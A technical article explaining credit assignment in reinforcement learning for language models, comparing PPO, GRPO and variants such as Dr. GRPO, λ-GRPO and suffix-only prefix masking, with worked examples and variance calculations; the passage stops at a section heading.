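# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models: whole-trajectory rewards, prefix-aware credit and suffix-only updates

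## Background: how one final score becomes an update to every token

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result that arrives only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The problem now arises routinely in training large language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and complete long tasks with tools. In most of this training, a program checks the final result and returns one score, which the learning algorithm applies to everything the model wrote. A solution with forty correct lines and a mistake in the last line counts as a failure, so the update penalizes the correct lines as heavily as the mistake.

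This becomes cruder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives example lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A grade-school arithmetic problem takes about 500. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 per problem in a US mathematics competition. In one set-up where models repair software, they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, with a single score at the end.

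### Terms

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software samples one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions, is the model.

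A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. A cut at any point divides it into a prefix, the part before the cut, and a suffix, the part from the cut onward. Two trajectories share a prefix if they begin with the same tokens, and the branch point is the position where they first differ. A prefix is valid if its steps contain no error. A valid prefix is not necessarily promising, because it can lead into an approach that the model almost never manages to finish. The prefix value measures promise as the probability that the current model succeeds when it continues from that prefix.

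An outcome reward is a single score for the final result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model, a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek scored programs using a compiler and test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checks the format, such as whether the reasoning is between designated tags. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. None of these rewards checks whether the intermediate steps are correct.

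### From a reward to a gradient

Training changes the model's parameters, written θ, so as to raise the reward that the model earns on average. The direction in which to move them is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\;A_t\right]$$

Here q is the question, o the answer, |o| its length in tokens, and π the probability that the model gives to token t after the question and the earlier tokens. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely at this position. The advantage A multiplies this gradient, so the update makes the token more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Nearly all of the dispute about credit assignment is over what value A should have at each t.

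The simplest choice is to use the final reward for every token. This gives the right direction on average, but any single batch is very noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward. The baseline can depend on the question and the prefix, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the next token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If the log-probability gradient of each possible next token is weighted by that token's probability, the sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

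The natural baseline is the prefix value. If the reward comes only at the end, a token's exact advantage is then the value of the prefix with that token minus the value without it, which is how much the token changed the chance of success. A routine correct line barely changes that chance, while the slip sharply lowers it. No one knows these values exactly, and the two main algorithms differ in how they deal with that.

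### PPO: a forecast at every token

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, years before anyone used it on language models at scale. PPO estimates the prefix value V with a learned function, the critic, which for language models is usually a second network. The critic learns to forecast the final reward from any intermediate state, so each token can have an advantage of its own. Leaving out discounting, which language-model training rarely uses, the estimate is

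$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where δ is the change in the forecast from one token to the next, plus any reward that arrives at that step.

The credit given to a shared prefix depends heavily on λ, which is set between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token receives only the change in the forecast that it caused. Tokens in a shared prefix therefore get the same advantage whether the trajectory succeeds or fails, because the forecasts along the prefix are the same. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the forecast at that point, so the shared tokens get a positive advantage in the trajectory that succeeds and a negative one in the trajectory that fails. Using a critic therefore does not by itself prevent correct early steps from being penalized for a late mistake.

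### GRPO: a comparison within a group

DeepSeek's researchers dropped the critic. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current model writes a group of G answers, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The formula does not depend on the token position t, so every token of the answer receives the same number. This is called trajectory-level credit. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) contrasts this approach with PPO, noting that the group baseline cannot adapt to the state the trajectory has reached and gives no credit within the episode. DeepSeek used groups of 64 for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.

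Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With right-or-wrong rewards and a share p of correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore largest on questions the model almost always gets right. If one answer in sixteen is wrong, each of its tokens gets −3.87, while each token of the fifteen correct answers gets +0.26.

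The objective that the optimiser maximises wraps these advantages in two further devices:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)}{|o_i|}\right]$$

Here i indexes the answers in the group and t indexes the tokens in each answer. The importance ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and changes as the optimiser makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, sets a token's gradient to zero once ρ has moved far enough in the intended direction, which means above 1+ε when the advantage is positive and below 1−ε when it is negative. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0. They measured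 a score of 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, saying that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one risks instability. This makes the lower clipping bound, 1−ε, equal to −9. Since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, the clip could never stop an update from lowering a token's probability, whether or not the token was correct.

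The other device is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before the training or from an earlier stage of it. It is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}-1$$

with both probabilities conditional on the question and the earlier tokens. GRPO subtracts β times this from each token's term. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1. Liu and colleagues set it to zero. Their reasoning is that the penalty exists to keep a model within the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule that compares an answer with the reference has no such region.

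### Dividing by length

The factor 1/|o| in the objective affects which answers the training favours, because it gives a token in a short answer more weight than a token in a long one. Liu and colleagues point out that short correct answers therefore get more reinforcement per token, and long wrong answers get a milder penalty per token. They also object to the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both the length factor and the division by the standard deviation.

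Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. All five open-source PPO implementations that they inspected had the same fault of dividing by answer length, although the PPO objective as they write it has no such term. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) plays down the effect in GRPO, arguing that positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step. That balance does not remove the preference for long wrong answers over short wrong ones, which Liu and colleagues' training curves show. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, used in a method called DAPO, which divides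 by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has the same weight.

### Four answers to one question

Take an arithmetic problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and 5 trays with 12 rolls each, then sells 37 rolls. How many are left? The right answer is 107. Suppose that the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
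| A | 6 × 14 = 84 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 84 + 60 = 144 | 144 − 37 = 107 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 6 × 14 = 84 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 84 + 60 = 144 | 144 − 37 = 117 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 6 × 14 = 74 | 5 × 12 = 70 | 74 + 70 = 144 | 144 − 37 = 107 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 5 × 12 = 50 | 6 × 14 = 84 | 50 + 84 = 134 | 134 − 37 = 97 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5 (dividing by four, not three), so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

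A and B are identical up to the last number. Each token in their shared prefix follows the same text in both, so its log-probability gradient is also the same. A adds that gradient to the update and B subtracts it. If the two answers are equally long, these contributions cancel, leaving only the desired change, which makes 107 more likely after "144 − 37 =" and 117 less likely.

The cancellation is a coincidence of this group's scores and lengths. If D had also been right, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. A would then get +0.58 and B −1.73, for a sum of about −1.15 on the three correct lines, so the update would make correct arithmetic less likely. If C had been wrong instead, A would get +1.73 and B −0.58, and the sum on the same lines would be about +1.15. The lines themselves are identical in all these cases. If B had also checked its result and ended up twice as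 long as A, dividing by length would halve B's contribution at each token, and with the original scores the update would make the shared lines more likely.

In a single update, B's first three lines are correct but receive the same negative advantage as its error. This penalty cancels out only on a prefix that all four answers share, where the four advantages add up to zero. Even there, it cancels only if the answers are equally long or the algorithm does not divide by length. Whether the penalty on correct lines persists when averaged over many groups is a separate mathematical question.

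### Why developers gave up the critic

A critic could in principle tell line 3 from line 4, but many developers abandoned it in 2024 and 2025. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the critic takes a lot of memory, since it is typically about as large as the model in training, and that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to learn accurate forecasts for all the others. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes forecasting harder still, since the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. The evidence that GRPO also learns better is mixed. In DeepSeek's own comparison on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse at the common setting of λ = 0.95 but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. This may be because, at 0.95, a change in the forecast a hundred tokens later reaches a token with a weight of only about 0.006. *R-Search* (2025), on models that learn to use a search engine,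 reports faster convergence with GRPO and attributes this to a critic that is unstable early in training. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, cites one project that found PPO notably stable at λ = 1 and another in which PPO clearly beat GRPO. Convenience and memory explain the shift away from critics better than any settled result about accuracy does. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic still dominate practice.

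Information about single steps can also come from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each intermediate step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a well-known one on 800,000 human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such models central to fine-grained credit assignment. *DeepSeekMath* had already used one in a version of GRPO where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps, so a low score on the last step also lowers the advantage of tokens in the first.

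### The mirror problem

Answer C in the table makes 6 × 14 ten too small and 5 × 12 ten too large, but the errors cancel and the final answer is still 107. Both false lines receive +1, the same as the correct arithmetic in A. They are rewarded for the same reason that B's correct lines are penalized, which is that every token receives the final score. Lightman and colleagues noted this weakness of automatic grading, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

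*FAPO* (2025) used a language model as judge, along with a manual look at some cases, and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts of various models. In a simulation that used a model's accuracy on a problem as a proxy for training progress, the share of these flawed successes stayed around 30% as accuracy rose. These figures depend on the judge, which can make mistakes. When the researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect flawed successes during training and gave them the same negative signal as failures, performance improved significantly, though more slowly at first. This signal still applies to the whole trajectory, so a flawed success with one bad line is penalized on all of its good lines too.

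## What theory says about penalising a valid prefix

A single update can penalize correct lines for a later mistake. But training consists of thousands of updates, and the same prefix appears in both successful and failed attempts. The long-run effect depends on the average of these updates, which has a simple form for trajectory-level credit.

### The average push is right

Write h for a prefix, π(h) for the probability that the model writes it, V(h) for its value and b for the baseline. One attempt that begins with h and earns the reward R pushes the prefix tokens by (R − b)∇log π(h), since the log-probability of a prefix is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Averaging over all the ways in which the model might continue gives

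$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h)\mid h\big]=\big(V(h)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(h)$$

On average, the update therefore makes a prefix more likely if the model succeeds from it more often than the baseline, and less likely otherwise. V(h) already includes the risk of a late mistake, so no extra penalty accumulates on the prefix.

The same holds for single tokens. Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO from the policy gradient theorem by treating the final reward as one unbiased but very noisy sample of a token's value. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the token leaves the average gradient unchanged, so we can replace b in the analysis with the value of the prefix just before the token. The average coefficient is then the token's exact advantage, even though GRPO doesn't estimate any prefix values.

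Mishra and colleagues nonetheless describe GRPO's credit assignment as a failure. Their uniform-credit theorem formalises trajectory-level credit for the case of one final reward and no discounting. They conclude from it that GRPO ranks answers against each other but cannot identify which tokens within an answer were good. This is true of a single answer but not over many, because helpful tokens appear more often in successful answers. They also derive a bias for tasks with several turns, which arises from comparing every turn with the value of the starting state. With a single final reward, the bias equals the value of the current state minus the value of the first one. This difference depends only on what has already happened, so by their own argument about baselines it makes each advantage less accurate without changing the average gradient.

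GRPO's baseline is slightly unusual in that the group mean includes the reward of the answer under comparison. Without the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 1/G, or about 6% in a group of 16, and leaves its direction alone. With right-or-wrong rewards the division doesn't change the direction either. If p is the chance of a right answer to the question, then

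$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\mid\text{right}]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\mid\text{wrong}]=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}$$

In any group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO gives the right ones a positive weight and the wrong ones a negative weight, so both contribute a positive multiple of ∇p. *SocialRL* (2026), on training models for multi-turn social interaction, shows more generally that GRPO follows the policy gradient up to a positive scale, with a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/G.

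*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It shows that, in groups with both right and wrong answers, the estimated advantages are too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones. If a model solves a question 10% of the time and writes groups of four, about two thirds of the groups contain no right answer. In the mixed groups the mean reward averages 0.29 instead of 0.1, so the estimated advantage of a right answer is too low. The bias is real, but the groups left out of this calculation contribute no gradient anyway. The bias changes how much weight a question gets compared with other questions, and does not turn a good prefix into a bad one.

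All of this assumes one update on fresh samples from the current model. The proof doesn't cover clipping, reused samples or division by answer length.

### Noise, with numbers

Suppose the model opens a problem in one of two ways, each half the time, and succeeds 60% of the time after one opening and 20% after the other. The baseline is the average success rate, 0.4, so the better opening has an expected advantage of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. A single attempt with the better opening gets +0.6 if it succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. The standard deviation is 0.49, about two and a half times the expected advantage. Over four attempts with this opening, the advantages add up as follows.

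| Successes in four attempts | Probability | Net push on the better opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | −1.6 |
| 1 | 15.4% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 34.6% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 34.6% | +1.4 |
| 4 | 13.0% | +2.4 |

Over four attempts, the better opening's net push averages +0.8, four times the expected advantage, yet it is negative about 18% of the time. It is negative 40% of the time with one attempt, about 6% with 16, and less than 0.1% with 64. The worse opening gets a positive net push over four attempts about 18% of the time.

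Using the group's own mean as the baseline helps a little, because luck with one opening also moves the mean. If a group of eight contains four attempts with each opening, the net push on the better opening, before any division, is half the difference between its successes and the other's. This is negative only when the worse opening has more successes, which happens about 5% of the time. In another 14% of groups, the two openings tie and neither gets a net push.

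This noise does not affect all tokens equally. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) shows that the push on a sampled token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to the size of the advantage times one minus the token's probability. If the model gave a token 99% probability, the push is a hundredth of what it would be if it depended on the advantage alone. Advantages with the wrong sign therefore do most of their damage where the model had several plausible options, such as when choosing which approach to try.

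Mishra and colleagues suspect that uniform credit has the further drawback of limiting the update to very few directions. In a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model training on grade-school arithmetic, they measured an effective rank (the number of directions that matter in a gradient) of about 2, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. But they varied only the group size, not the credit rule, so the experiment can't show that uniform credit is responsible. The model still learned faster with larger groups.

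### Correct but unpromising

On average, training raises or lowers a prefix's probability according to its value, not its correctness. Suppose every line of the 20% opening is correct, but it chooses coordinates that lead to algebra the model usually gets wrong. Its expected advantage is still −0.2, regardless of the number of samples. More samples reduce the noise, but they also make it more certain that a valid prefix with below-average value will be penalised.

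Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the model will be used as it is now, it should learn to avoid the algebra. But V(h) measures success under the current policy, which changes during training. If the model could learn the algebra within a few hundred updates, the coordinate approach might become the better one, but by then training may have made that approach too rare for the model to practise.

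*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which a valid prefix is penalised. The best path starts with an early choice, L, whose reward depends on a later choice. The starting policy picks at random at both points, so L looks bad at first. Methods that evaluate one decision at a time initially moved away from L, even as they learned the right later choice within about one iteration. A method that evaluates two successive decisions together moved towards L at once. It reached 90% of the best possible return in 1.38 iterations on average, while the other three took at least two. All four eventually reached at least 97%, so here the penalty only delayed learning. The delay grows with the number of decisions before the reward.

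A rule that stops penalising valid prefixes is therefore either removing noise around the right average or overriding that average because the current values predict future ones poorly.

### A prefix that the whole group shares

If every answer in a group begins with the same text, the group holds no information about whether that text was a good idea, and the ideal update would leave it alone. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens. At a shared token the log-probability gradient is the same in every answer, so the net push is that gradient times a single number

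$$W=\sum_{i}\omega_i\,\hat A_i$$

where ω is the weight that the algorithm gives to answer i and the sum covers the answers that share the token. If all the answers share it and all the weights are equal, W is zero because the advantages add up to zero.

Dividing by length makes the weights unequal. Suppose a group has two right answers of 100 tokens and two wrong ones of 200, with advantages of +1 and −1. Then W is 2/100 − 2/200 = +0.01, which is as large as the weight on a token that only one of the right answers contains. The update makes the shared text more likely, although the group gives no evidence in its favour. If the wrong answers are the short ones, W is −0.01 and the update penalises the same text. Under Dr. GRPO and DAPO, W is zero.

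Dropping answers has a similar effect. CPPO, a variant designed to speed up training, ignores answers whose advantages are close to zero. In a group with fifteen right answers at +0.26 and one wrong one at −3.87, a threshold between 0.26 and 3.87 removes all fifteen right answers, so the shared beginning receives −3.87 with nothing to offset it.

Clipping also disturbs the balance once the optimiser makes a second update from the same batch. If a shared token's probability has risen too far, clipping removes the positive pushes and leaves the negative ones, and if it has fallen too far, clipping does the opposite. In both cases, the remaining pushes move the probability back to where it was.

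### The process reward inside GRPO

More often, only some of the answers share a prefix. The sum of their advantages is then the number of those answers times the difference between their mean reward and the group's, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Sullivan and Koller (2025) based a theorem on this result in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*.

The answers in a group can be arranged in a tree that branches wherever the texts diverge. Each stretch of text between two branchings counts as a step, and its reward is the mean final reward of all the answers that contain it. A step's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Using these step-level advantages gives exactly the same loss as ordinary GRPO with one reward per answer. The losses are equal because answers that share a step have the same importance ratio and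 the same KL penalty at each of its tokens, and replacing each answer's advantage with the average over those answers leaves the sum of the advantages unchanged. The proof assumes one update per batch and DAPO's division by length instead of GRPO's original one.

In the baker's problem, answers A and B share three correct lines, and one of the two answers succeeds. The implicit reward of the shared lines is 0.5, which equals the group mean, so their advantage is zero. If D had also been right, the shared lines would have had an advantage of −0.58, applied once for each answer. This matches the −1.15 from adding the separate advantages of A and B.

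The mean reward of the answers that pass through a prefix is a Monte Carlo estimate of its value, so Sullivan and Koller's theorem is the finite-group counterpart of the result about averages. The theorem also limits what "process reward" can mean here, because GRPO uses no information beyond the outcome rewards. If two answers share a step, the step's implicit reward is the average of their final scores. Once an answer diverges from all the others, every remaining token gets that answer's own final score, even if a late mistake lowered it.

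The benefit for text depends on how much the answers overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. Only twelve of 6,700 groups of six answers had no partial overlap, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. But this test is easy to pass, because two answers need to share only one more token after the others have diverged. Their other measure, the share of an answer's tokens that lie in a shared prefix, is more informative. It rose steeply as the reward levelled off, when the model's answers had become more alike.

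Sullivan and Koller also consider it a flaw that the loss counts each step once for every answer that contains it. A step shared by many answers therefore gets a large boost if its advantage is positive, which discourages exploration, and a large penalty if its advantage is negative, even if the best answer in the group contains it. In their example, three of six answers begin with the same tokens and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared beginning has an advantage of −0.22, and the loss counts it three times, although it leads to the only perfect score. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share the step.

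The first test of λ-GRPO was a toy task in which GPT-2, a small early language model, picks left or right four times. One path earns +1, the other paths with the same beginning earn a negative reward, and all the rest earn +0.7. λ-GRPO took the best path more often than GRPO in all six configurations. In the configuration with the largest gap, λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time over the last 50 training steps, and GRPO 0%. The GRPO models had found the best path early but later stopped taking it.

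On five mathematics benchmarks, with two small models and two settings of the KL penalty, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons:

| Model and KL penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 1B, none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 1B, 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The figures are averages over the benchmarks. In the first row, GRPO made the model worse, so part of the gap comes from λ-GRPO avoiding that damage. Margins of error on individual benchmarks were as large as nine points. λ-GRPO also reached a higher peak on the validation problems in fewer than half as many steps. Sullivan and Koller name the small models and the single training set as limitations, and say that the correction only lessens the penalty on good answers with a bad beginning.

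It is doubtful that the repeated counting is a flaw. The policy gradient weights every choice by its probability, so an opening that the model chooses nine times in ten should supply nine tenths of the samples. Dividing by the count gives rare and common openings equal weight, and the average update is then no longer the gradient of expected reward. The toy task shows why this might still help. In the configuration where GRPO scored 0%, the seven neighbours of the best path each earned −1. For a model that picks at random, the opening they share with the best path therefore has an expected reward of −0.75, compared with +0.7 for the alternative. The exact gradient leads away from that opening, as it does from any correct opening with a low expected reward. λ-GRPO succeeds there by departing from the gradient in favour of exploration, so its results are not evidence that GRPO miscounts.

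### Evidence, transport and update

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) separates credit assignment into three parts. Evidence is whatever indicates success, such as a checker's verdict, a judge's score or the outcome of an extra continuation. Transport turns the evidence into an advantage for each token. The update turns advantages into a change to the model, and includes clipping, the KL penalty and normalisation. Trajectory-level credit is the simplest transport because it broadcasts the same advantage to every token.

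Separating evidence, transport and update is useful because methods that protect a prefix usually change several of them at once. Sampling new continuations from an intermediate point adds evidence about that point, masking the prefix changes the transport, and dropping the division by length changes the update. If a method that does all three beats GRPO, the mask may have contributed little to the improvement.

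In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only which turns are updated. They trained a model on tool-use tasks in which the user leaves out a necessary detail until the next turn. With one score per trajectory, accuracy stayed near its starting point of 43.5% whether they updated all turns, the turn before the missing detail arrived, the turn after it, or a random one. Accuracy rose to 47.3% when they updated the turn before the detail arrived using a reward specific to that decision. The gain is small, and they call the result directional, but it suggests that choosing which tokens to update is not enough if the reward applied to them is uninformative.

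They also give a formula for how informative that number is. For a fixed prefix x, action a and reward z, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x)=\mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,a]\big)+\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x,a)\big]$$

The variance in reward has two parts, one from differences between actions and one from luck in what follows them. In the example with two openings, the total variance is 0.24. The choice of opening accounts for 0.04 of it and later luck for 0.20, so five sixths of the variance gives no information about the opening. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case during training. Every surviving answer in one group contained the same clean refusal to act without the necessary tool, yet the rewards varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened afterwards.

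### What a suffix-only update gets right

Suppose the trainer fixes a prefix h, lets the current model write several continuations, and updates only the suffix tokens. The prefix then has the same role as the prompt, and it contains no choices by the model that need credit. The earlier argument, with h in place of the question, shows that the average update is the exact gradient of V(h), the chance of success from that point. *BRIAR* (2026), which trains on branching trees of reasoning, proves that such a batch contributes zero gradient to the log-probabilities of the prefix tokens.

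Samanta and colleagues mask the prefix when they train on continuations from a point in a failed attempt, and they use the group's own mean reward as the baseline. Since all the continuations share the prefix, their updates to it would cancel even without a mask, apart from a remainder left by dividing by length. The mask makes more difference when answers with different beginnings share one baseline. It also matters when the current model did not write the prefix. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) replays beginnings from saved attempts and masks them so that these older tokens do not receive the advantage of a new continuation.

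Whether the result is exact depends on where the continuations come from. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model diagnoses a failed attempt and retries from the point of error with the diagnosis in view. Training then hides the diagnosis. The retries are not samples of what the model would write after the prefix alone, so the result does not apply to them, with or without a mask.

Even with proper samples, the mask does not isolate the decision at the branch point. *RTPO* (2026), a method for agents, compares continuations from one shared state and notes that they differ both in the action chosen there and in independent luck afterward. A good action still receives no reward if a later turn goes wrong. The suffix is itself a trajectory with its own prefix, so a late mistake penalizes the correct steps between the branch point and the error.

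### What it gives up

The chance of success is a sum over prefixes, each with its probability and its value. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\sum_h V(h)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(h)}_{\text{whether to reach }h}+\underbrace{\sum_h \pi_\theta(h)\,\nabla_\theta V(h)}_{\text{what to do from }h}$$

A suffix-only update trains the model on what to do from h, but not on whether to get there. In the example with two openings, it can raise the 60% and 20% success rates, but it doesn't directly change how often the model picks each opening. Always picking the better opening would raise overall success from 40% to 60% with no improvement in how the model finishes. To match that, suffix training would have to raise both success rates by 20 points. Because the same parameters produce prefix and suffix, the update will probably change the choice of opening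 indirectly, but not necessarily in favour of the better one.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) analyses masks that separate the roles of a multi-role agent, but its argument applies to masking in general. Masking changes the expected update rather than only reducing its noise. The difference from the full update is the average, over trajectories, of the advantage times the summed log-probability gradients of the removed tokens. It is zero only if those tokens are uncorrelated with the advantage, which for a prefix means that the choices within it don't affect success.

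Tokens can be removed without this bias. *PS-PPO* (2026) saves computation by cutting answers off at a random point during training, and divides each remaining token's contribution by the probability of keeping it. Prefixes could be treated the same way, for example by including them in one update out of four with four times the weight. The gradient would be right on average, but noisier on the prefix than with no mask. Samanta and colleagues have a simpler remedy, which is to fill half of each training batch with ordinary full attempts from the prompt, with their own mean and no mask, so that choices early in the answer still get a gradient. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that resets aimed at states with room for improvement need fewer samples than random resets.

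The choice of h also matters, because even the exact gradient of V(h) is of little use if the model no longer reaches h. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows that the usual safeguard, the importance ratio, can fail to detect this. Suppose an older version of the model often began with a token c and always wrote the same word after it. The current model also always writes that word after c, but almost never begins with c. The word's importance ratio is exactly 1, as it would be for fresh data. The mismatch between the prefixes in the data and those the current model produces can therefore be arbitrarily large while every ratio in the suffix looks normal.

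### R3L's variance bound

Shi, Chen and colleagues justify R3L's mask on the prefix by its effect on noise. If T is the length of the trajectory and T_pivot the position of the error, they state that

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_{\mathrm{R3L}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_{\mathrm{GRPO}})}\le\frac{T-T_{\mathrm{pivot}}}{T}$$

With an error 60% of the way through, the variance would be at most 40% of GRPO's. The proof sums the same per-step variance over T steps for GRPO and T − T_pivot steps for the masked update, which requires the steps to be equally noisy and uncorrelated.

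The assumption of no correlation is nearly true when half of the answers in a group are right. The log-probability gradients of different steps are uncorrelated, since each averages to zero given the steps before it. Every advantage in such a group is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and multiplying the gradients by it leaves them nearly uncorrelated. In lopsided groups, the squared advantages differ between right and wrong answers, so steps that jointly affect success become correlated, and the true ratio can be lower or higher than the bound.

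Equal variance is much less plausible. Suppose a model writes an answer of 100 tokens. It was 99% sure of each of the 80 tokens before the error, and gave two options equal probability at each of the 20 after it. For a choice between two options, the variance of the gradient with respect to the logit is the probability times one minus the probability. This is 0.0099 for each early token and 0.25 for each late one, or 0.8 and 5.0 in total. Masking the first 80 tokens therefore leaves 86% of the original variance, whereas according to the theorem it should leave 20%. A model is probably less sure of itself around its mistakes than before them, so real answers may well be closer to this example than to the assumption. R3L also multiplies the positive advantages of successful attempts by three, which adds variance not included in the proof.

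Shi, Chen and colleagues add that the shared prefix works as a control variate, a correlated quantity subtracted to cancel noise. They calculate how much variance this removes from the difference between the original attempt's gradient and the retry's. But the update contains that difference only when the two attempts have equal and opposite advantages, and in that case the prefix's gradient terms cancel without a mask.

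The larger problem is that the bound compares updates with different targets. Masking every token would reduce the variance to zero, but the model would learn nothing. A fair comparison has to count what the mask leaves out as an error. For the better of the two openings, the correct average push is +0.2. The masked update always gives 0, so its squared error is 0.04. The full update, averaged over n attempts with that opening, has no bias and a variance of 0.24/n. With four attempts its expected squared error is 0.06, so the mask is more accurate. With six attempts the two errors are equal, and with sixteen the full update's error is 0.015. Later batches reduce it further as long as the model changes slowly, while the masked update's error on this choice stays at 0.04.

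## Measurements of failed attempts and of what the penalty does to them

Whether masking the prefix is worthwhile depends on how much correct text failed attempts contain and how the penalty affects that text. Researchers have measured both, mostly with small models.

### How much of a failed attempt is correct

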